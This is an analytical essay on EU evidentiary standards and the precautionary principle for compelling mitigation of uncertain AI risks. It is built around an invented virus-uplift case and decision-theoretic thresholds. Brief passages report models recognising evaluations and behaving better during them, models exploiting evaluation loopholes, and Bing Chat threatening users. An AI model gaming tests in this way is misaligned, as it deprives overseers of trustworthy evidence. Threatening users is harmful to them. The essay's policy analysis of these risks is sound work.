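# Evidentiary standards for compelling mitigation of uncertain advanced AI risks

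## What it means to compel action on an uncertain risk

Public authorities sometimes order companies to reduce a risk before anyone has proved that the risk is real. Regulators of food, pesticides and medicines have done this for decades, and the European Union has now given its executive, the European Commission, similar powers over artificial intelligence (AI). Evidentiary standards are the rules for how much an authority must know before it may use such a power.

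Suppose the Commission suspects that a newly released AI model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. In its evaluators' tests, amateurs using the model did much better than amateurs using a search engine on some written exercises, but no better on others. The Commission wants to order the developer to add filters that block requests for such help and to vet customers who ask for unfiltered access. The developer objects that the model has hurt nobody, that the tests prove nothing, and that the filters would also shut out vaccine researchers.

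Although the case is invented, the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after that date, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). When a journalist asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), the Commission's spokesman answered that it could demand mitigation and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

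### Four questions in one dispute

"The tests prove nothing" could mean that the evidence is too weak, that the Commission should have produced more of it, that requiring filters is too burdensome given such weak evidence, or that a court should strike down the order. EU law treats these as separate objections.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The Commission might have to show that the model probably gives amateurs dangerous help, or only that there are solid scientific reasons to suspect that it does. Mixed test results fail the first standard but may meet the second.

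The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short of the standard, so it matters most when tests are inconclusive. Such results justify the order if the developer must show that the model is safe, but not if the Commission must show that it is dangerous. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of Commission policy, says that makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives in the EU must prove safety, while for most other goods consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger. An authority acting on precaution may shift the burden to a producer case by case, but cannot do so for all products. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that AI developers often keep control of key information about their models. A regulator that has to prove danger may therefore need evidence from the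 company it wants to restrain.

The measure must also be proportionate, meaning suitable, no more restrictive than necessary, and not excessive for its aim. The Commission could require the developer to keep records of suspicious requests, filter them, or withdraw the model. Evidence that supports record-keeping may not support withdrawal, so a developer can concede that the suspicion is reasonable and still successfully challenge the measure as disproportionate.

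The last step is review by a court. Where an authority has wide discretion over a complex technical matter, EU judges look for a manifest error of assessment, meaning a mistake plain enough to justify annulling the decision. They do not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), a dispute over pesticides and bees, the EU General Court held that a challenger must bring enough evidence to make the authority's factual assessment implausible. If test results are mixed, a court applying that rule might well uphold the order to add filters, but it might equally have upheld a decision to leave the model alone. A ruling in the regulator's favour is therefore weak evidence that the danger exists.

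### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, whatever the chance that it will. A risk combines the probability that a hazard causes harm with the severity of that harm. In the virus case, the hazard is the model's ability to give working instructions. The risk also depends on who uses the model, whether they have a laboratory and the skill to work in it, and what the filters catch. Filters can greatly reduce the risk without changing the model's underlying ability.

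These definitions follow the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), known as the General Food Law. The regulation defines a hazard as a biological, chemical or physical agent in food or animal feed, or a condition of the food or feed, which excludes AI models. The EU General Court defines a hazard more broadly, as any product or procedure that can harm an interest protected by law, and an AI model fits that definition.

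A risk is scientifically uncertain when the available studies are not enough to establish whether it exists or how large it is. Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, distinguishes uncertainty about the hazard, the risk and the method. The virus case involves all three. Evaluators may not know whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. They know even less about how many people with the intent and the equipment would ask for it. A written exam and a supervised laboratory trial can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

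This kind of ignorance is different from evidence that a risk is small, though a developer could truthfully announce "no evidence of danger" in either case. Suppose evaluators make 300 independent attempts to get a working protocol out of the model, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The evaluators can therefore conclude, with roughly 95% confidence, that the chance per attempt is below 1%, at least for attempts like theirs. That is evidence of a low probability, though perhaps not low enough if thousands of people try. If they had made no attempts, they would also have seen no successes, but every probability from zero to one would be compatible with what they knew.

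The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a set of guidelines on when and how to act under uncertainty, addresses a version of this problem. Toxicologists with animal data can allow for uncertainty with a safety factor, for example by setting the permitted daily intake of a substance well below the dose that seemed harmless. But the Commission observed that scientists sometimes suspect a causal link they have not demonstrated and have no model from which to extrapolate. There is then no number to apply a safety factor to, and decision-makers must still decide whether to act. In the Commission's view, the lack of a quantified probability should not be used to justify inaction.

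### Who assesses and who decides

EU law divides the work between two groups. Risk assessment, the scientific part, has four steps. For the AI model, assessors would identify the hazard (help with making viruses), characterise it (which viruses, and how bad an outbreak could be), estimate exposure (how many people could get that help, and under what safeguards), and combine these findings into an overall description of the risk, including the uncertainties. The EU General Court requires authorities to entrust this work to scientific experts, who must use the best available data and work independently and transparently. The assessment need not provide conclusive proof. Where data are too poor for a full assessment, the experts must still do what they can, so that the authority has some understanding of what is at stake when it decides.

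Risk management means deciding what level of risk is acceptable and what to do about a risk above that level. A virologist may be able to estimate how much an AI model raises the odds of an outbreak, but virology can't determine whether faster vaccine research is worth that increase or who should bear it. The European Commission called the choice an "eminently political decision", and the General Court likewise leaves it to the institutions responsible for choosing society's level of protection. Those institutions may weigh how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might be delayed, but they may not insist on zero risk, which the court regards as unattainable in practice.

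Leonelli explains the arrangement as a preference for democratic legitimacy over technical expertise, and contrasts it with systems in which expert agencies both assess and manage risks. Assessment and management are less separate than the definitions suggest. Assessors who lack data may assume the worst case at each step, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that combining such assumptions exaggerates the real risk while giving some assurance against underestimating it. Whether to err in that direction is partly a value judgement, and scientists make it before politicians see the assessment. Leonelli goes further and argues that the threshold for regulating is never purely scientific, even where regulators claim to follow only the evidence. That seems right for AI, where evaluators must decide how much expert coaching to give a test subject, and how long to try to break a filter,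 before they report a result.

### The precautionary principle in EU law

The precautionary principle in EU law allows authorities to act against a risk before anyone has fully shown that it is real and serious. Ferri, in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*, traces it from German environmental law to the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Maastricht Treaty brought the principle into European law the same year. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012) now commits EU environment policy to the principle but does not define it.

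EU judges extended the precautionary principle beyond the environment. In a 1998 ruling on "mad cow" disease, Ferri recounts, the Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports on precautionary grounds, without naming the principle. The EU General Court has since described it as a general principle of EU law that covers public health, safety and the environment. That court has described the principle both as *requiring* authorities to take appropriate measures against potential risks and as *allowing* them to act under uncertainty, which leaves unclear whether a regulator that hesitates is obliged to act.

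According to Leonelli, the only definition of the precautionary principle in EU legislation is Article 7 of the General Food Law. Under that article, authorities must first assess the available information. If they identify possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists, they may adopt provisional measures while they wait for better science. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

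The European Commission's Communication of 2000 is older and broader. Ferri links it to a trade dispute in which the United States and Canada successfully challenged Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, after which the Commission needed to distinguish legitimate precaution from disguised protectionism. The Commission asked authorities to keep precautionary measures proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones, to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and to revisit the measures as the science develops. Authorities can act without imposing a ban, for example by funding research or warning the public, and a considered decision to do nothing may also count as action. The Communication is guidance and cannot alter the treaties or legislation, but the courts have drawn on it and added that a restriction may not rest on mere conjecture.

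None of these texts was written with AI in mind. Article 7 covers food and feed, and Article 191 covers the environment. A developer challenging an order would most likely face the principle as judges have generalised it, or through the wording of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that gives the Commission its new powers.

### The two EU courts

A company that receives an order from the Commission can challenge it before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. If the court annuls the order, the law treats it as if it had never existed. In a dispute about a fine, the court can also raise or lower the amount. Cases take about 20 months on average, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the General Court*, and an AI developer may well have replaced the model in question by then. This court issued many of the early precaution rulings under its former name, the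 Court of First Instance.

The Court of Justice, the higher court, answers questions about EU law from national courts and hears appeals from the General Court, but only on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the Court of Justice*. Parties cannot appeal how the General Court weighed the evidence. Losing parties appeal about a quarter of the General Court's decisions, and the Court of Justice overturns about 6% of all decisions, appealed or not. In practice, the General Court therefore makes the final decision in disputes over what a set of model tests showed.

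### Which AI risks, and why they are hard to demonstrate

The risks at issue are biological attacks and cyberattacks carried out with AI models, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence. Over 100 experts contributed to it, as did an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the EU, the UN and the OECD.

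The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, so part of that risk needs no precautionary argument. The difficulty is that a model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for the people who repair them. In biology, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. This is close to the invented case, except that the companies acted without an order. On loss of control, One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* reports that the experts judged in February 2026 that systems did not yet have the necessary capabilities but were steadily improving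 in relevant areas. Cornelißen reported that by September the Commission's spokesman was telling providers to get their advanced models "under control".

Evaluators can't ethically stage an epidemic to see whether an AI model helps cause one, as researchers can dose bees to test a pesticide. They instead test parts of the task or harmless substitutes, so people can dispute whether the results apply to the real task. There is also no accident record to consult, because the worst harms have not happened and might happen only once. The probability of harm also depends on what human attackers decide to do, which no test of the model can measure. If safeguards prevent an attack, the developer can cite its absence as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary.

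CADE reports that pre-release test results do not always predict how a model behaves in real use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A run of 300 failed attempts is much weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. Better tests would help, but they take time, and evidence about a harm often arrives only after the technology is in wide use. The dispute over whether AI policy should wait for stronger evidence starts from this problem, which One Giant Leap calls the "evidence dilemma".

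## Arguments for a high and a low evidentiary bar

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues explain that the evidence dilemma arises because AI capabilities change faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about their effects. Governments that act early may get stuck with measures that turn out to be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma stems from gaps in scientific understanding and from developers having information that outsiders lack. Competition between companies and the slowness of public institutions make it worse, and would remain problems even if the evidence were good.

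Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not argue that acting too early or waiting too long is the worse error. They describe acting and waiting in general terms, but government action could range from requiring a company to fill in a form to making it withdraw a model. Much of the dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is about which of these measures need strong evidence.

### The case for a high bar

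The dispute grew around SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. It would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause harm such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Five days earlier, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) had argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". The paper did not define "highly committal", but it warned that significant legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

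That warning assumes that committal policy has significant downsides and is hard to reverse. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that regulation would certainly delay large benefits to prevent harms on which experts disagree. One answer is to make the rules easier to change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their controls. The EU's provisional food-safety measures take a similar approach.

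Revision may be slow, however. Bengio and colleagues point out that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month, so an outdated rule can stay in force for a long time. But the same delay is a reason not to wait. A commentary in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, notes that if lawmakers start only when a danger appears and then need another 24 months, they may finish too late. Some failures to act are also irreversible. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters the developer has published for download. The difficulty of revising rules therefore supports a high bar for legislation that is slow to repeal, but gives much less support to a high bar for an order to one company, which an authority could lift within days.

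A related worry is that early rules entrench poor measures. The EU's AI Act and a now-revoked US executive order both singled out models by the amount of computing power used to train them, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in a 2024 statement that there was "no solid evidence behind these numbers". The worry was reasonable, because developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not capture.

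*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of the veto, draws a different lesson from entrenchment. Because early technical and governance choices about the internet lasted for decades, it concludes that policymakers should build safety into AI's early design choices while they can. A lack of rules can also become entrenched once companies have built their businesses around it. To correct bad thresholds, the report recommends a procedure for updating the number and, if necessary, replacing what it measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that the harm from a bad threshold depends on what happens to a company that crosses it. A mistake means some unnecessary paperwork if the company only has to register its model, but the paper accepts that regulators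 need a careful cost-benefit analysis if crossing the threshold bars deployment.

Opponents of SB 1047 also objected to its focus on catastrophes that nobody had observed. In a letter quoted by Casper and colleagues, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress criticised its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The concern is that speculative risks draw attention away from documented ones. In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues find clear evidence of harm from scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. They call the evidence unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale effects on jobs and loss of control. A regulator with few staff could reasonably start with fraud and abuse images.

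It is less clear that a high bar would lead regulators to focus on documented harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, made the same demand for evidence to dismiss rules on AI discrimination, which is a documented harm. Uncertain risks can also become documented ones. By February 2026, after attackers had begun to use the technology, Bengio and colleagues were citing cybersecurity as an area with robust empirical evidence. The argument also rests on an empirical claim about how regulators and researchers divide their time, and that claim needs evidence too.

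The last argument for a high bar is that regulators should first show marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. Without that comparison, the Commission in the virus case could blame a model for instructions that anyone can find with a search engine. In a 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues recommend marginal risk as a framework for research. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and would depart from existing regulation only once the marginal risks are understood.

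Casado's condition is hard to meet before a model is in use because, as Casper and colleagues note, any forecast of marginal risk is partly speculative. Marginal risk also depends on what a new model is compared with. Some companies compare it with models already on the market. Suppose amateurs succeed at a dangerous task 5% of the time without AI, and each of ten successive models adds two percentage points. A regulator that ignores two-point increases would approve every release, and amateurs would end up succeeding 25% of the time. Comparing every model with a world without AI avoids this problem, but the regulator still needs test results, and often the developer's help to get them.

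### What Bommasani and co-authors ask for

Bommasani and co-authors support some regulation. Even the 2024 statement supports transparency requirements for advanced models, suggests a registry, and calls for an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real-world misuse. It also proposes a "blueprint" that would specify in advance which capabilities or harms should trigger which policy responses.

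In July 2025 the same seventeen authors and three new ones made more specific requests. They want governments to encourage testing before release, by outside experts as well as developers, and to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices to both the public and officials. They also want governments to monitor harm after release and legally protect researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith to study them. They point out that policymakers can also regulate the sale of biological materials, which would reduce the danger of biological weapons with or without AI. They acknowledge that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. In *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Bommasani said that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that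 a lack of good evidence does not paralyse it.

### The case for a low bar

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they object to postponing transparency and accountability rules until the evidence is strong, because those rules would help produce that evidence.

They argue first that evidence of disaster tends to arrive late. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05). The reasoning is the same as for the 300 failed attempts to get a virus protocol. Transformer points out that with AI, the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself, which people hope never to see.

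A sceptic can reply that this is true of every imaginable disaster, and that a lack of evidence cannot count in favour of a risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate it. Bommasani and colleagues counter in their California report that evidence includes more than observed harm. Researchers can also use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies, just as they can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists can calculate a bomb's effects from a well-tested theory, while Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. Predictions about AI can therefore count as evidence, but they deserve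 less confidence than predictions in physics.

The next premise, that developers hold much of the evidence, is easier to establish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Bengio and colleagues report that developers know what data they used, what went wrong in development and how their models did in internal tests, and that some have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help an opponent in court.

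Developers may reply that secrecy protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous details from attackers. Casper and colleagues propose giving authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version, which answers most of that objection. The premise supports a right to see the evidence, but an authority still has to examine that evidence before it can justify a restriction.

The third premise is that research favours harms that are easy to measure. Developers can readily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler biases remain in its associations and are harder to detect. Safety benchmarks (standard tests meant to measure harmlessness) may also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Ren and others, which found that many of these tests mostly reflected a model's general capability. Industry influence also matters, since AI companies publish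 a large share of the research and have funded or employed most academic computer scientists at some point. These are good reasons to think that the evidence is incomplete, but they don't show that the missing risks are large.

### The tobacco and fossil-fuel comparisons

Casper and colleagues also argue from history. They describe a "deny and delay" strategy in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted biased research and then insisted that the science was too uncertain to justify action. To show how similar the arguments are, they print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the source. The quotations come from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the Lofgren letter, and a paper by Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990.

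The similarity between the quotations proves little, because a statement that the evidence is too weak can be false about cigarettes and true about something else. The tobacco industry was disputing the cause of deaths that had already happened. By 1965 researchers could count the smokers dying of lung cancer and compare them with non-smokers. For the most severe AI risks, the dispute is about whether the harm will happen. Nobody can make a similar comparison for a pandemic caused with the help of AI, because there has not been one.

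Climate change is a closer match to AI risk. Scientists predicted damage from global warming and ozone loss before they could detect it, and those predictions led them to look for it. In 1991, when the human cause of warming was less certain than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN told climate negotiators on behalf of small island states that "the proof, we fear, will kill us". But climate scientists worked from known physics and could measure the gases building up in the atmosphere, whereas a forecast of AI misuse depends on what attackers choose to do.

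The four disputes that Casper and colleagues list are also a selective sample, because the warnings turned out to be right in all of them. A fair test of the argument would include warnings that proved false or exaggerated, along with what was lost by acting on them. Without those cases, the argument shows only that people who asked for more evidence were wrong in disputes chosen for that reason.

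The comparison holds up better as an account of incentives. A company facing regulation gains from delay whether or not its product is dangerous, and it can prolong the uncertainty by withholding what it knows. In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues use oil and tobacco this way to argue for transparency and independent checks. They explicitly decline to assume that AI companies have the same motives, and note that many of them have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Casper and colleagues are more suspicious. They point out that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, one of them as a vice president at Meta. That is a fair criticism of the disclosure, and the 2025 article does list its authors' outside interests, but the undisclosed ties do not refute the statement's argument.

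### Duties to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose resolving the dilemma by separating two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which improve understanding and usually cost less. Their 15 goals for governments all concern process regulation.

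| Purpose | Goals proposed by Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | AI governance institutes |
| Basic facts about models | Registration; documentation of intended uses and behaviour; records of computing power |
| Assessment of risks | Internal assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring reports after release |
| Readiness | Documentation of security measures; documentation of shutdown procedures |
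| Outside scrutiny | Access to documents for authorities and the public; court comparison of companies' documents; labels on AI-generated content; whistleblower protection; incident reports |

Most of these goals require a company to document its practices without prescribing its safety measures. For example, a developer would have to document whether it had a shutdown procedure, but would not have to create one. Casper and colleagues still expect documentation to change behaviour, because a careless company has more to fear from a lawsuit if courts can compare its precautions with its competitors'. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of the goals in full and five in part, and lacked only the one on court comparisons. Britain and Canada had only a governance institute.

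Some critics complain that these duties are burdensome, but Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding of them. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only if the evidence persuades policymakers, which they say is how evidence-based policy should work.

In the virus case, the Commission might require the developer to hand over its test records, allow an independent laboratory trial and report suspicious requests, even if the existing results were too weak to justify filters. That seems a sound response to mixed evidence, but the unfiltered model would stay available during the trial, and if it were an open-weight model, nobody could withdraw it when the results came in. Requiring tests before release avoids this problem, but it can delay a product for months,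 which burdens the developer much as a temporary ban would. Because procedural duties can also be burdensome, a regulator still needs some reason to suspect a risk before imposing the more demanding ones.

The duties may also fail to settle the question. Bengio and colleagues write that China, the EU and the United States have begun to adopt such measures, but too recently for anyone to know how useful they are. More reports will not help much if the underlying tests are unreliable.

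Still, there is broad support for disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. Bommasani and Casper both want more of all three, though they disagree about how much proof a restriction needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, also calls for evidence-generating reporting by leading developers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about restrictions and how firmly to commit to the disclosure duties. Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 statement gave regulators no definite role in its registry or monitoring, and set milestones so vague that existing work arguably met them.

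"If-then" commitments link the duty to produce evidence to a later restriction. A company or government decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. Transformer recommends them because people who disagree about whether the capability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Until then, the developer only has to make a plan and keep testing. Transformer would have the law require companies to make and keep such commitments, but considers it premature to legislate specific triggers, since nobody yet knows well enough which capabilities to look for or how to test for them.

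An if-then rule still requires a choice between a high and a low bar, because the wording of the trigger determines how much evidence is needed. "If tests show that the model gives novices meaningful help" sets a much higher bar than "if tests cannot rule out such help", since inconclusive results would trigger safeguards only under the second wording. Several developers applied a standard close to the second to themselves in 2025 when they added safeguards against biological misuse.

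### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin and colleagues challenge the assumption in the debate so far that governments are free to wait. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, starting from the claim that this risk is disputed but not zero. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This shows serious concern among experts, but a survey of opinion is not a scientific assessment of the risk.

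They then argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and extends beyond the environment, since treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety also reflect it. Its status is less settled than this suggests. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law, and some scholars still confine it to the environment. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has since told states to apply a precautionary approach to greenhouse gas emissions, but that ruling concerned marine pollution.

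Even where the precautionary principle applies, it may permit action without requiring it. The Rio Declaration rules out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, so a government may still delay for other reasons, such as expense. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2011 opinion in which the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal required states to exercise due diligence wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also suggest that the principle could make developers prove safety, but concede that this reading lacks sufficient international support. On cost, they cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

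Druzin and colleagues also appeal to the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials. The standard of proof is a serious obstacle to this argument. In cases about threats to particular individuals, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to life, and a disputed future catastrophe would not meet that test. Druzin and colleagues prefer the approach of the UN Human Rights Committee, which in 2019 asked states to address "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. But the committee endorsed precaution specifically for environmental harm. In a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about rising seas, it considered threats 10 to 15 years away but did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life.

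Human rights law binds states and does not directly bind AI companies, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. An authority would still need a domestic or EU law that allows it to give a developer orders. A duty of due diligence also leaves the choice of measure largely open, so a government could argue that it had met the duty by making developers test their models and report incidents, without restricting any model.

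## Calculating how much evidence is enough

A duty of due diligence does not settle how much evidence would justify a particular order. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to calculate this from the cost of the order, the share of the risk it removes and the size of the possible harm. These inputs are uncertain for AI, but the calculation still shows which of them the answer depends on.

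### The threshold

Suppose the Commission is considering an order that would cost society C, counting forgone benefits as well as the developer's expenses. If it does nothing, there is a probability p of a loss L, so the expected loss is p × L. If it issues the order, which removes a share e of the risk, society pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − e) × L. The order is worth its cost when

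C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L,

which rearranges to

p > p*, where p* = C / (e × L).

The threshold p* is a standard of proof expressed as a probability. It is high for burdensome measures, and low for measures that are effective and impose little burden, or when the possible loss is very large. It equals 50%, the "more likely than not" standard of English and American civil trials, only when wrongly issuing the order would do as much damage as wrongly withholding it.

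This example uses invented figures to compare two measures against a possible loss of €1 trillion. A 90-day delay before release costs €2 billion and removes half the risk, so p* = 2 billion / (0.5 × 1 trillion) = 0.4%. A duty to report suspicious use costs €20 million and removes 5% of the risk, so p* = 20 million / (0.05 × 1 trillion) = 0.04%. The delay costs a hundred times as much as the reporting duty, but its probability threshold is only ten times as high because it removes ten times as much of the risk.

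### What a test result adds

Suppose the Commission starts with a 1% probability that the model will cause the loss, then orders a test that flags 80% of the models that would cause the loss (its sensitivity) and 10% of those that would not (its false alarm rate). Out of 10,000 models, 100 would cause the loss, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 990 of the other 9,900. A flagged model therefore has a probability of 80 / 1,070, or about 7.5%, of causing the loss. Among the 8,930 models that pass, 20 would cause it, or about 0.2%.

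| Evidence | Probability of the loss | Is the delay worth its cost? (p* = 0.4%) | Is the reporting duty worth its cost? (p* = 0.04%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Positive result | 7.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Negative result | 0.2% | No | Yes |

After a positive result, the model is still probably harmless, and the Commission could say so openly while ordering the delay. A related argument in the philosophy of science, the argument from inductive risk, holds that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Steel discusses it in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Critics object that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting as if it were true. That objection does not affect the threshold formula, which concerns only whether to act.

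The conclusion drawn from a negative result depends on the test's sensitivity. If that fell below about 64%, a model that passed would still have more than a 0.4% chance of causing the loss, and the delay would still be worthwhile. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would lower the sensitivity, and evaluators might not notice.

The starting probability matters at least as much. An official who began at 0.1% would move to 0.8% if the model failed the test and 0.02% if it passed. Before the test, that official would order only the reporting duty. The official would add the delay if the model failed and order neither measure if it passed. Two people who agree about the test, the costs and the size of the loss can therefore still disagree about what to do, because they started from different probabilities.

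### Waiting, and harm that nobody can undo

The Commission could also wait for the test result before deciding whether to order the delay. At a starting probability of 1%, ordering the delay at once prevents an expected loss of €5 billion and costs €2 billion, a net gain of €3 billion. Ordering it only after a positive result prevents an expected loss of €4 billion, because the test misses a fifth of the dangerous models. But the test is positive only 10.7% of the time, so the expected cost of the delay falls to about €0.2 billion and the net gain is about €3.8 billion. Waiting is therefore worth about €0.8 billion more than acting at once, minus the cost of the test.

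This assumes that nothing goes wrong during the test and that the order works just as well afterwards. Suppose instead that the developer releases the model in the meantime, and that the Commission could later suspend it for 90 days at the same cost. Waiting is then better than acting at once only if the suspension would be at least 80% as effective as the delay. That may be realistic for a model that runs on the developer's own servers and needs a week of testing. Suspending an open-weight model would achieve almost nothing, because other people would already have copies.

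The Commission could also hold back the release only until the results arrive. Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while information comes in. In the example, a premium of up to about €0.8 billion is worth paying. At €22 million a day, that covers 35 days of delay, so a short pause for testing would be better than ordering the full delay at once, but a six-month pause would not.

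This arithmetic leaves out a second meaning of irreversibility. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) distinguishes the economists' interest in keeping options open from the ethical view that some losses are different in kind. Money paid later does not replace a million dead people, which is a reason to set L very high, whatever the value of waiting. But precaution can also cause irreversible losses. If the delayed model would have sped up a vaccine, some of the people who die in those 90 days would have lived.

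### Whether anyone can know the probability

The example assumed a starting probability of 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction caused by AI reliably enough to base policy on it. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of past events. Astronomers can estimate how often giant asteroids hit, even though nobody has observed such an impact, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and modeling the physical system. There is no comparable model of technological progress and its governance.

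That leaves the judgement of forecasters, who disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate among skilled general forecasters, so some estimates could easily fall below the delay's threshold and others above it.

Track records cannot settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. Telling from their scores which was better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. No one could detect the difference in practice, but it would determine the decision in the example, because an official who relied on the second forecaster would delay every model ever built. The logarithmic rule also penalizes forecasters without limit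 for giving zero probability to something that then happens, but only slightly for overstating rare risks. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to err on the high side.

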